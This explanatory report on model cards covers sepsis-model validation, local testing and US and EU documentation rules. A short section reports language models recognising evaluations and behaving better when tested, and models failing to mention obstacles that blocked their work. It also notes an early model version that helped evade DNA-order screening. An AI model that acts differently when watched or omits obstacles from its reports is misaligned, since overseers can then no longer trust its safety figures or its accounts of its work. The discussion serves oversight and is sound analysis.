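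Mamirov and colleagues ranked xAI among the best developers, with a score of about 80%. They give 45% of their marks for safety evaluations and critical risks, while the index gives a lot of weight to training data, computing power and what happens after release. They use three language models to score whatever documentation a web search finds, which cost less than $3 for 50 models. The 2024 index relied on information that the companies supplied, so it could cover unpublished facts but depended on the companies' cooperation.

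An overseer can therefore learn little from a single transparency score without its list of criteria. The results for particular topics are more useful. In the $3 exercise, each of the 50 models could earn 4 points for documenting tests of deceptive behaviour. Together they lost 148 of the 200 points available, or 74%, and they lost 58% of the points for child safety evaluations. These scores measure only whether documentation exists, so a developer can get full marks for describing a bad result in detail.

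### When a model recognises a test

A language model can sometimes tell a test from real use, perhaps because the situation in the prompt is contrived. If it then behaves better than usual, the figures in its model card will be too favourable. This problem does not arise with the lender's credit model, which receives the same four numerical inputs for a held-out loan as for a real application and so cannot distinguish them.

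OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), as quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing when it was being evaluated. The trade publication Forkast reports that Apollo Research, an outside tester, found such signs in 41.1% of samples from the model's predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, when it reasoned at length.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of real tasks, but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 41% of the tests, the measured rate of misbehaviour is 0.59 × 5%, or about 3%. If the next version recognises 90% of them, the measured rate falls to 0.5%. The card would show a sixfold improvement even though the model's behaviour in real use had not changed.

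A model that recognises a test doesn't always change its behaviour. A developer can check by comparing samples that show signs of recognition with those that don't. But the signs are mostly remarks in the model's written reasoning, so samples in which the model recognises the test without mentioning it end up in the wrong group. Developers can also make the tests more like real work. The GPT-6 Astra card includes a section on forecasting misbehaviour by simulating how OpenAI's staff use its coding agent.

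Models may behave better when they recognise a test, so unfavourable results are more reliable than favourable ones. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the new models took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks, but in two tests more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work. Test recognition could partly explain the first finding, but is less likely to explain the second, because a model that recognised a test would probably have mentioned the obstacles. An overseer should look for the rate of test recognition next to each safety figure, and be wary of any improvement that coincides with a rise in that rate.

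### The case for voluntary cards, and its limits

Outsiders have learned things from voluntary model cards that they could not otherwise have known, such as the racial gap in OpenAI's child-safety classifier. Developers can also add new topics quickly. Recent cards have sections on whether a model recognizes that it is being tested, a problem not anticipated in the 2018 proposal. A fixed official format might have taken years to include it.

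Publication also lets others find mistakes, and developers have corrected some of them promptly. Two days after releasing its card for Claude Fable 5, Anthropic fixed several errors, including figures labeled with the wrong model name. OpenAI revised the alignment section of the GPT-6 Astra card six days after publication and expanded its account of the tests' limitations.

The testing behind a card can improve the model. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes how an outside group got access to the model three weeks before release. With the separate biological filters switched off, an early version rarely refused requests for help evading the screening of DNA orders. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied a new version that refused every such request in the test. Versions with the full safeguards had refused throughout, so the fix added a second layer of protection.

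The voluntary approach is weak because the developer decides which tests to run, which results to publish and when. OpenAI could have declined SecureBio's help, and in 2025 Google broke a public promise by publishing a card late. Mamirov and colleagues suggest a compromise in which developers add a common set of 20 to 30 machine-readable fields to their existing cards. This would make omissions easy to spot, but developers could still leave the fields blank.

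Market pressure has not filled the gaps so far. Among the 500 models that Chae and colleagues examined, the most widely used did not have the best cards, though they should have if customers insisted on good documentation. The company that wrote a card did predict its content. A hospital that chooses a model because many others use it may find that none of them asked for the results missing from its card.

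## Checking a model card against the place of use

Even a complete model card describes the developer's cases, which may differ from the deployer's. Before relying on a card, a deployer can go through it with someone who knows the local records and someone who will act on the output. They should make six comparisons:

1. Intended use: compare the planned use with the card's intended and out-of-scope uses. If the card rules out the planned use, stop here.
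2. Model version: match the version number on the card to the installed software. If the vendor retrains the model on local records, the card's results describe a different model.
3. Population: compare the share of positive cases, the ages and the types of case, and find out which cases the developer left out. Rotterdam's training data, with only 52 people under 27, would have failed this comparison.
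4. Recording of inputs: check units and codes, what a blank means, and how soon each value reaches the system. A laboratory result that takes four hours cannot inform a prediction in the first hour.
5. Decision threshold: find the threshold behind the card's error rates and compare it with the planned one.
6. Staff response: write down what staff will do when the model flags a case, and how many flags they can handle in a day.

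For an open-weight model, the first step may involve reading a separate use policy and a licence as well as the card. Chae and colleagues point out that common open-source licences grant broad rights that conflict with such policies. The licence may therefore permit a use the developer warned against.

### What happens when the base rate changes

The base rate is the share of cases that are positive. Suppose a model catches 80% of true cases and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. If the base rate is b, its precision, or share of correct flags, is:

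precision = 0.8b / (0.8b + 0.1(1 − b))

| Base rate | Correct flags per 10,000 cases | False flags per 10,000 cases | Precision | Positive cases among the unflagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,000 | 500 | 89% | 18% |
| 21% | 1,680 | 790 | 68% | 5.6% |
| 2% | 160 | 980 | 14% | 0.5% |

At a base rate of 2%, about six in seven of the same model's flags are wrong. Overall accuracy rises from 85% in the first row to 90% in the last, so a card that gave only accuracy would make the last setting look best.

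If only the base rate changes, the share of true cases caught and the false positive rate stay the same, because each is calculated within one class of cases. AUC, which compares positive cases with negative ones, also stays the same. Precision, the false omission rate, overall accuracy and the number of flags change. Predicted probabilities that were right at a base rate of 21% will generally be too high at 2%.

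In practice, other things usually change too. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested version 2 of the Epic Sepsis Model at three hospitals near Boston. The model warns staff that a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. At one fixed threshold, its error rates varied greatly with age:

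| Age | Base rate | Sepsis cases caught | Others wrongly flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 34 | 0.7% | 35.2% | 0.8% | 22.9% |
| 34 to 69 | 2.7% | 58.9% | 8.9% | 15.6% |
| Over 69 | 7.0% | 67.1% | 32.2% | 13.7% |

Precision was highest in the group with the lowest base rate, because the model rarely flagged young patients. Applying the oldest group's error rates to the youngest group's base rate would have predicted a precision of 1.4%. The formula gives a useful first estimate, but only a local test can show whether the error rates hold at the place of use.

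### Why Epic and Michigan disagreed

Epic Systems, a leading US supplier of electronic health records, released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. In 2021, researchers at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, tested the model on nearly 40,000 hospitalizations and found an AUC of 0.63. The model flagged almost one patient in five, and only 12% of those flagged had sepsis.

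University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* attributes the gap in AUC to how Epic and the Michigan researchers defined sepsis. A different base rate alone could not explain it. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and did not credit the model for alerts that came after a clinician had acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, did not call Epic's analysis wrong, but considered its definition imprecise and not clinically meaningful. A buyer comparing model cards therefore needs to know how each developer defined and timed the outcome.

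*Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (University of Michigan, 2024) reports a later study of 77,000 patients in which the model's AUC depended heavily on when its scores were taken. The AUC was 0.87 using scores from the whole hospital stay, 0.62 using only those from before patients met the criteria for sepsis, and 0.53, barely better than a coin toss, using only those from before anyone ordered a blood culture. The researchers think some inputs may have reflected clinicians' suspicion of sepsis. The first version used antibiotics as an input, so if an importance ranking had put antibiotics near the top, a reviewer would have had reason to ask when that information became available.

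Results also varied between hospitals. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, list AUCs from 0.54 to 0.72 for the first version of the Epic sepsis model at nine hospitals. The two lowest AUCs came from hospitals where about 12% of patients had sepsis, and the two highest from hospitals where 4% to 5% did. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse where more patients had cancer or several conditions at once.

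Outside tests match some of a developer's figures more closely than others. Patel and colleagues found a pooled AUC of 0.79 for Epic's model of general deterioration, against 0.80 in Epic's own tests. For Epic's end-of-life model, they found 0.76, against Epic's 0.89. A buyer therefore cannot correct a vendor's figure by subtracting a standard amount.

### The second version at four health systems

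Epic released a second version in 2022, a gradient boosting model that hospitals can train further on their own records. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems that had all done this local training. For each system, they found the threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases.

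| Health system | Base rate in the test | AUC | Threshold that catches 60% | Precision at that threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The AUCs broadly support Epic's reported range of 0.83 to 0.86, and the new version beat the old one at every site. But the thresholds do not transfer between sites. Michigan would catch fewer than 60% of its cases with Emory's threshold of 37, and Emory's staff would face more false alarms with Michigan's threshold of 14.

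The 60% figure also leaves out some patients. Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from the first hour if no blood count is available. At Michigan, this excluded 30% of sepsis cases from the test because those patients met the criteria for sepsis before the model had produced a usable score. The model therefore caught at most about 42% of all sepsis cases there. A hospital with a slow laboratory could have the same problem, even if its patients resembled Emory's.

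An Epic spokesperson told TechTarget, in *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, that the studies Patel and colleagues pooled mostly concerned first-generation models, and that Epic advises local validation. Both points are fair, but in August 2025 more than 100 organisations were still using the first version of the sepsis model, compared with 95 using the second. The good results for version 2 are not relevant to hospitals still using version 1.

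### Testing the model silently first

The most informative local test is to run the model on current cases without showing anyone its output. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, describe how Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals, did this with the second version of Epic's sepsis model. They matched each input to its local equivalent, trained the model on about 250,000 past visits, and recorded its scores for 198,494 new ones. They also read 35 patient records to check that their database queries identified sepsis correctly.

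Running the model without showing staff its alerts keeps it from influencing its own results. Live alerts may prompt staff to order cultures and antibiotics, which are part of the usual research definition of sepsis. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated accuracy in their study, although sepsis rates did not change noticeably after the new version went live.

The silent test gave AUCs of 0.85, 0.89 and 0.94 under three standard definitions of sepsis, with the same model and the same patients. The 0.89, for the definition used in training, fell to 0.75 among patients admitted through the emergency department. In about two-thirds of all visits, the emergency department sent the patient home, and very few of these patients had sepsis, so including them made the model's task easier. A hospital that planned to use the model only on admitted patients would learn more from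 the 0.75.

The test should also assess alerts as staff would receive them. Tuttle and colleagues found an AUC of 0.86 when they used the peak score from each hospital stay, with six false alerts for each true one. When they assessed the predictions hour by hour, the AUC fell to 0.62 and false alerts rose to 24 for each true one. Muting alerts for eight hours after each alert lowered the AUC to 0.53, because an early false alert could silence a later, useful one. This drop may overstate the harm, since staff might still be watching a patient after the first alert, but it is a good reason to test the muting rule along with the model.

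A local test needs enough positive cases. Among 2,000 patients with a base rate of 2%, only 40 are positive. If the model detects 32 of them, its measured sensitivity is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 65% to 90%.

If accuracy does fall, *Rethinking external validation for the target population* (2026) suggests looking for the cause by testing the model separately on local patients who resemble those in the development data. If the model works well for these patients but poorly for the rest, the likely problem is that the rest differ from the patients it was developed on. If it works poorly for both groups, analysts should look for a fault in the model or the local data.

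### Rerunning the rankings and curves

Before comparing charts, a deployer can send the same 20 invented records through the vendor's copy of the model and the installed copy. Unless the vendor has retrained the local copy, the outputs should match exactly. If they don't, the versions differ or the local system converts an input differently, and someone has to find out which before comparing the charts.

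The deployer then repeats the developer's analysis on local cases, with the same importance score, error measure, grouping of features and grid of values. Differences in the results suggest different follow-up checks:

| Local result | Possible explanation | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| An input's importance drops almost to zero | Staff leave the field blank, or nearly everyone has the same value | Count the blanks and plot the values |
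| Importance drops, but the input varies as much as before | The input is less closely linked to the outcome here | Compare predicted and actual outcomes at each level of the input |
| Importance rises sharply | The input varies more here, or a few extreme values dominate | Look for wrong units and mistyped values |
| The partial dependence curve changes shape | The input interacts with another whose values differ here | Draw separate curves for each group |

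A small difference between the vendor's importance score and the hospital's may be noise. Suppose the vendor's score for a blood test is 0.010, with a 95% interval of 0.007 to 0.013, and the hospital's is 0.006, with an interval of 0.001 to 0.011. The difference is 0.004, and its margin of error, calculated from the half-widths of the two intervals, is √(0.003² + 0.005²), or about 0.006. Since the margin exceeds the difference, chance could explain it. With ten times as many local patients, the margin would shrink to about 0.003, and the same difference would need an explanation other than chance.

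A single number for the agreement between two rankings can hide this uncertainty. *Learning Stable Predictors from Weak Supervision under Distribution Shift* (2026) uses rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and −1 if one reverses the other. One of its comparisons has only two features, so without ties the correlation must be either 1 or −1. With 50 features, random swaps among the unimportant ones can lower the correlation even if the top five stay in place.

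SHAP rankings need extra care because the values depend on the comparison data. *VARSHAP* (2025) shows that the SHAP values for one case can shift even when the only changes to that data are among very different cases. A different SHAP ranking at the place of use therefore doesn't prove that the model treats anyone differently. The deployer should ask which comparison data the vendor used and, if possible, run the local cases against both that data and local data.

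### When to renew a card

Some changes make part of a card out of date immediately, while other parts remain valid.

| Trigger | What to redo | What can usually stay |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining, including on local records | All test results, rankings and curves | The intended use, if the purpose is the same |
| A new population | The base rate, error rates for each group, checks on inputs, rankings and curves | The description of the model |
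| A changed threshold | Error rates for each group and the expected number of flags | Rankings by squared error and curves of the score, since neither uses the threshold |
| An incident | The limitations and out-of-scope uses, after a test on similar cases | Results that the incident does not call into question |

Local training counts as retraining, so each of the four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied needed its own results. An incident may also reveal a fault in how staff use the model. If a patient deteriorates while alerts are muted, the muting rule needs retesting, even if every score was correct.

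Gradual changes have no obvious trigger, so the card should also give a date for the next review. Mass General Brigham recalculated accuracy every week during its silent test and found no drift. But an average can hide a change in a small group, so *Cohort-Anchored Foundation Models for Electronic Health Records* (2026) recommends monitoring groups of similar patients separately. It also notes that newer models trained on health records routinely lose accuracy when moved between institutions.

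### How many hospitals check

Most US hospitals report doing some local testing. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, analysed a survey that asked what share of a hospital's predictive models anyone had evaluated on data from that hospital or its health system. These are the 2024 answers from hospitals that used such models:

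| Evaluation on local data | At least a few models | All or most models | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 82% | 71% | 15% |
| Bias | 74% | 57% | 21% |
| After introduction | 79% | 58% | 18% |

The share that tested all or most models was up from 63% in 2023 for accuracy and from 44% for bias. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reports 61% and 44% from an earlier study. Those figures are close to the 2023 shares for all or most models, so comparing them with the 82% would greatly exaggerate the improvement.

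The answers are self-reported, only about half of hospitals responded, and the survey had no question about how good the tests were. A hospital that ran one check on a few hundred patients could give the same answer as Mass General Brigham. Hardly any hospitals said they had tested none of their models for accuracy, but 15% did not know, which is worrying because the survey went to the person who knew most about the hospital's information technology.

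Hospitals with fewer resources test their models less. Only 41% of independent hospitals had tested most of their models for accuracy, compared with 76% of hospitals in a larger system. Pennic (2026), in *CCM and KLAS Research Report*, reports that in a more recent survey, 93% of health systems used AI, but fewer than half had a dedicated data environment for testing it.

In the 2025 hospital survey, 74% of hospitals with predictive AI used models from their record-system vendor (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026, *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*). A small hospital without analysts could ask that vendor to run the silent test and return the results by group, or share the work with similar hospitals nearby. It would still need its own threshold and a staff member to check how the inputs reach the model.

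## What regulators require to be documented

Regulators can require developers to supply information they leave out of voluntary model cards. US health regulators have done so since 2025 but are about to stop. US bank regulators offer guidance instead, and the European Union has passed detailed requirements but postponed many of them. None of these regimes explicitly requires a feature importance ranking or a partial dependence plot.

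| Regime | Who writes the document | Who receives it | Must it explain the model's overall behaviour? | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US certified health software | The software developer | Users in hospitals and clinics | No, but it must name certain sensitive inputs | Ends on 28 December |
| US bank models | The bank, partly from vendors' material | The bank's own validators and managers | Optional | Guidance that regulators do not enforce |
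| EU high-risk systems | The developer | Authorities get a full file, deployers get instructions | Yes, in general terms | Postponed to December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU general-purpose models | The developer | Authorities, companies that build on the model and, in part, the public | Only "as applicable" | In force for new models since August 2025 |
| EU automated decisions about a person | The body responsible for the decision or score | The person concerned | It must explain that person's result | In force |

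### The 31 facts about a predictive tool

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US health department, runs a certification programme for electronic health records. Developers join voluntarily, but more than 96% of hospitals and 78% of office-based physicians use certified products (Mintz, *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, 2024). In January 2024 ONC published its HTI-1 rule, which made openness about predictive tools a condition of certification. Developers had until 31 December 2024 to comply (HIMSS, *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet*, 2024).

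The rule applied to any tool that learns relationships from training data and uses them to produce an output such as a prediction or a recommendation. A sepsis alert and a readmission score both qualify. For each tool, the developer had to give users 31 "source attributes" in plain language, on the screen or through a link. The regulation sorts them into nine groups:

| Group | Attributes | Example for a readmission score |
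|---|---|---|
| Details and output | 4 | Who built it, who paid, and what the number means |
| Purpose | 4 | For which patients and which staff |
| Out-of-scope use | 2 | Not for children |
| Development and inputs | 4 | Whether race, sex or age is an input |
| Fairness in development | 2 | How the developer tried to reduce bias |
| External validation | 4 | Who tested it elsewhere, and on whom |
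| Performance | 5 | Accuracy and fairness, in the developer's data and in outside data |
| Ongoing maintenance | 4 | How often someone rechecks accuracy |
| Updates | 2 | When the next version is due |

The list resembles the card that Mitchell and colleagues proposed, and ONC called the requirement an "AI model card". ONC required disclosure of whether a tool used certain sensitive inputs, but not of how heavily the tool relied on them. A hospital could learn that its readmission score used age without learning whether age dominated the score or hardly affected it.

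The requirement had two other weaknesses. For external validation and several other attributes, a developer could comply by stating that the information was not available, so a card could be complete without showing that anyone outside the company had tested the tool. ONC also narrowed the rule before adopting it. According to the law firm Hooper Lundy, it covered only predictive tools that a developer supplied as part of its own certified product. A hospital that bought a similar tool from another company had no right to the same information.

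### Why the agency withdrew the requirement

ONC proposed ending the requirement in December 2025 and made that final on 26 October 2026, in a rule called HTI-5. The rule removes 14 of the programme's 60 criteria, revises seven and leaves 39 unchanged. Pennic (2026) reports in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* that the rule ends the display of source attributes, the duty to keep them up to date, and federal audits of how developers manage risks and watch for declining accuracy. The final rule, ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), takes effect 60 days after publication. A clinician's blog post, Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), gives the date as 28 December, so the requirement formally still applies in early December.

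The proposal, printed in the Federal Register (2025), cited a presidential order to remove barriers to AI and gave four further reasons:

1. Software developers had reported that most clinicians lack the time or the technical background to use the information.
2. The expected benefits had not appeared. In 2024 ONC had estimated that better-informed choices of sepsis models could save up to $3 billion over ten years.
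3. Other technology companies sold similar tools without having to meet the same requirements.
4. Developers found the requirements burdensome and said that they held back innovation.

The reasons for the final decision are much the same. According to *HHS Cut 14 Health IT Rules, Not 34* (Gayed, 2026), an investment newsletter that welcomes the change, ONC had seen no benefits that justified the cost. ONC left the oversight of algorithms to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, and to existing rules against discrimination.

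The health department expects HTI-5 to save $108.1 million a year. Most headlines use a figure of about $1.5 billion, which is the value today of saving that amount every year forever, discounted at 7% a year. These savings come from all the changes in the rule, and the model cards account for an unknown part of them. Whether dropping the cards is justified depends on their benefit, which nobody measured. If even two-fifths of the old sepsis estimate had been right, the cards' benefit for that disease alone would have exceeded the roughly $1.1 billion, before discounting, that the whole rule would save over ten years. If ONC is right that the benefit was close to zero, almost any saving justifies dropping the cards.

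### The objections

Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, answered all four reasons in a letter for the California Department of Justice (2026). On the third, he argued that certification works as a mark of trust and influences the whole industry, so ONC should not lower its standard to match companies it cannot regulate. On the fourth, he objected that ONC had counted the burden on developers but not the burden it was moving to hospitals. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act requires health providers to make reasonable efforts to find out which of their decision tools use race, sex, age or disability as inputs. The source attributes supplied much of that information, and without them each hospital has to get it from the vendor.

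The letter also recalls an algorithm that hospitals and insurers used to choose patients for extra care, which Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined in 2019. It predicted the cost of care as a stand-in for the need for care. Black patients tended to have lower costs because they had less access to treatment, so the algorithm underestimated how ill they were. An importance ranking would not have exposed this, since the inputs may have predicted costs well. A description of the output, one of the 31 attributes, could have exposed it. A committee that read "predicts next year's costs" on the model card would have had an obvious reason to question using the tool to find the sickest patients.

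A large majority of the public comments opposed removing the cards, according to Nonalgorithmic. Commenters also opposed ONC's plan to scrap its 13 privacy and security criteria, and the agency gave way on that plan. Gayed reports that small and rural providers had worried most, because they have the least power to get such features written into a contract. Gayed sees both decisions as following the principle that federal rules should protect what buyers cannot easily verify for themselves. By that principle, model cards seem to deserve the same protection, because a rural hospital cannot verify what data a vendor trained a model on and has no more bargaining power over a model card than over an audit log.

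### What US bank regulators expect

From 2011, banks followed a Federal Reserve letter, SR 11-7, which covered all kinds of models, from credit scores to interest-rate forecasts. It called for documentation detailed enough for people unfamiliar with a model to understand how it worked, its limitations and its key assumptions. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators replaced it with SR 26-2.

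The Federal Reserve's new letter, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), has only two sentences under the heading "Documentation". They recommend adequate records mainly because these help a bank to keep operating, track recommendations and fix faults. Elsewhere, the letter says that a bank should begin with a clear statement of the model's purpose, keep an inventory with enough information to understand each model's risks, and document the main design choices, assumptions and selection of data when it validates the model. The letter no longer includes the standard that documentation be clear to a reader unfamiliar with the model.

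On understanding, the letter stresses limitations. Even an accurate model can carry high risk if staff misuse it, and a bank that extends a model to a new purpose should consider further analysis first. The lender in the running example would have to think again before scoring small businesses. Validation should normally come before first use and has three parts:

- **Conceptual soundness**: whether the design, assumptions and data make sense.
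- **Outcomes analysis**: how predictions compare with what happened.
- **Ongoing monitoring**: whether the model still performs as products, customers and markets change.

Global explanations fall under the first of these. Where checking a model's theory is impractical, the regulators suggest "interpretability measures" or a comparison with other models. That suits gradient boosting, which has no economic theory to check. A validator could look for implausible shapes in the partial dependence curves, or train a readable additive model and see how much accuracy the bank would lose by using it instead. But the regulators name no method and set no standard for the result, so a bar chart alone might count as an interpretability measure.

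The same principles apply to models a bank buys. Vendors may withhold code, data or methods as proprietary, but the bank should still understand the model's design, development data and performance, have someone validate it, and monitor its results. The bank should also document and justify any changes made to suit its business. This is sensible, but it puts the whole task on the buyer, whereas SR 11-7 had also set out what vendors should provide, including test results and a clear account of a product's limitations.

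The regulators state that failing to follow the guidance "will not result in supervisory criticism". They can still act if poor model management leads a bank to break the law or operate unsafely. SR 11-7 was also guidance, but many banks treated it as nearly compulsory. A validator who asks a reluctant vendor for error rates by group now has a weaker document to cite.

The regulators expect the guidance to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It excludes generative AI and agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out tasks by themselves, because these are "novel and rapidly evolving". Banks must work out their own controls for such systems. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from one of the three regulators, announced plans to ask for information on how banks use them. It also withdrew the OCC's 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models. A separate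 law, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, still gives applicants refused by a US lender the right to the specific main reasons.

### The EU's file for authorities and instructions for deployers

The EU's AI Act treats a system as high-risk if it is used for certain sensitive purposes, such as scoring people's creditworthiness or deciding who is eligible for public benefits. AI in certain regulated products, including many medical devices, is also high-risk. The developer of a high-risk system must write two documents.

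The first is technical documentation for public authorities and the bodies that certify products. The developer must complete it before selling the system, keep it up to date, and retain it for ten years afterwards. Annex IV of the Act requires much more than an ordinary model card contains. The documentation must include where the training data came from, how the developer labelled and cleaned them, signed and dated test reports, accuracy for the specific groups on whom deployers will use the system, foreseeable unintended outcomes, and a plan for monitoring after sale.

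Annex IV also comes closer than any of the US texts to requiring a global explanation. The developer must describe the system's general logic, what it is designed to optimise for, and "the relevance of the different parameters". The Act does not define "parameters". In machine learning the word usually means the numerical weights a model learns, and a list of the relevance of millions of weights would not be useful. In EU rules on how online platforms rank products, it means the criteria that determine the ranking. If the Act uses the word in this second sense, a chart of permutation importance would be a natural way to comply. But the Act does not specify which score to use or which data to compute it on, so a developer could satisfy the wording by submitting the most flattering of several rankings.

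The second document is the instructions for use, which go to the deployer. They must be concise, complete, correct and clear, and cover the intended purpose, accuracy, known risks and the human oversight the system needs. Some of the most useful items are conditional, since the developer must report performance for specific groups only "when appropriate" and describe features that help to explain outputs only "where applicable". A hospital could therefore receive less detail about group error rates than the authority has on file, and it has no general right to see the file.

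None of these requirements applies yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for sensitive uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. A lender's credit model falls under the first date, and a hospital's risk model that counts as a medical device will usually fall under the second. Until the relevant date, a European buyer who wants error rates by group has to negotiate for them.

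### Documentation for general-purpose models

The Act has separate duties for developers of general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, which SR 26-2 leaves out. These have applied to newly released models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to impose fines since August 2026. Developers of older models have until August 2027. A developer must produce three accounts of the model for different readers:

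- Authorities can request technical documentation on the model's design, training, testing, data and energy use.
- Companies that build the model into their own products must get enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations.
- The public gets a summary of the content used for training, on an official template.

Under the EU AI Act, developers of free, open-source general-purpose models do not have to produce technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build the model into their own systems, unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

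The phrase about the relevance of parameters appears here too, qualified by "as applicable". The qualifier is realistic, since nobody can rank the inputs of a model that takes free text. Only the training summary has to be public, which limits an outside overseer more. The long system cards that companies publish contain much more about how a model behaves, but they are still mostly voluntary.

### A refused phone contract in Vienna

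People subject to an automated decision have a more direct right under the EU's data protection law, which lets them ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The EU's Court of Justice interpreted this phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided on 27 February 2025.

A mobile phone company refused a customer, known as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria found CK not creditworthy enough. When CK asked how Dun & Bradstreet had reached that result, the information it provided suggested that CK's credit was good. After years of proceedings, a court in Vienna asked the Court of Justice what information Dun & Bradstreet had to give CK.

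The Court held that the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to CK's data, in a concise and intelligible form, so that CK can understand which data it used and how. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because most people could not understand them. The Court suggested that it might be sufficient to tell people how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. If a company regards some of the information as a trade secret, it must give that information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's interest in an explanation.

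A global ranking alone would hardly meet this standard, because it is the same for every customer and cannot show how the company used CK's data. In the earlier credit example, missed payments ranked first, but the lender refused an applicant who had missed none and was using 95% of their credit. The ranking would point this applicant to an input that did not raise their score. A better answer is: "You have no missed payments. We refused you because you were using 95% of your available credit. At 90% or less, we would have approved you." The lender can read the 90% figure from the point where the applicant's ICE curve for credit use crosses the threshold. The same software that draws a partial dependence plot can therefore supply the kind of explanation the Court described, if the lender keeps the individual curves.

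A ranking could still be useful background, for instance to an authority checking whether the stated reasons are plausible across many cases.

The right is strongest when no human is meaningfully involved in the decision. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court held that producing a score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. This stops lenders and score providers from shifting responsibility to each other. The AI Act adds a right that also covers decisions people make with the help of most kinds of high-risk system. The deployer must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This explanation can help someone whom a caseworker refused on the basis of a risk score, but it may reveal less about the model's logic than CK can demand.

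### Whether anyone read the compulsory cards

In arguing to end its requirement, ONC said that nearly a year after the source attributes became available, it had "no publicly available evidence" that any doctor, nurse or administrator had opened, recorded or changed one. It also knew of no case in which the model cards had led a hospital to drop a poor algorithm or test one on local data.

The claim about clinicians is plausible. A nurse responding to a sepsis alert has to treat the patient and has little time to read about external validation. Even Nonalgorithmic, which opposes the change, accepts that few clinicians read the cards at the bedside. Buyers don't seem to have reacted quickly either. Eight months after the cards became compulsory, more hospitals were still using the first version of Epic's sepsis model than the better second version, although many factors other than the card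 affect when a hospital upgrades.

The lack of public evidence is weak evidence that nobody used the model cards. Records of who opened them belong to vendors and hospitals, which had no duty to publish those records. When the agency said clinicians lacked time, its source was a letter from the EHR Association, which represents the software developers. The EHR Association (2026) has since welcomed the final rule in general terms, without mentioning model cards.

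The number of clinicians who read model cards may also be the wrong measure of whether the cards are useful. Some commenters told ONC that the real readers were the teams that buy, approve and monitor software. Suppose a hospital has 2,000 clinicians and a committee of five that approves predictive tools. If all five read every card and no clinician does, only about one user in 400 has read a card, but the cards have informed every approval.

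The evidence in favor of model cards is stronger on the need for them than on their use. In an inquiry that California's Department of Justice began in 2022, many hospitals reported relying on vendors' assurances that their tools were unbiased, and generally could not see how vendors had built them. Some had removed race from the data but reported no check on whether this reduced bias. The findings show that hospitals lacked information, but they are poor evidence that the cards solved the problem, because the inquiry began more than two years before the cards became compulsory.

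The same letter cites the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies. In the coalition's March 2025 survey, about 90% of the more than 150 members who responded rated transparency as important. Saying so takes little effort, and people who join such a group probably care about transparency more than most. Thirty-six health systems had also put the coalition's own model card into use. This is stronger evidence of interest because adopting a card takes work, but it doesn't show that a card changed a decision.

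ONC could easily have run a better test by asking a sample of vendors how often anyone opened the cards, and asking hospital committees to name one purchase that a card had changed. It could also have checked whether local testing rose after January 2025, though that comparison would need care because local testing was already becoming more common before the requirement began.

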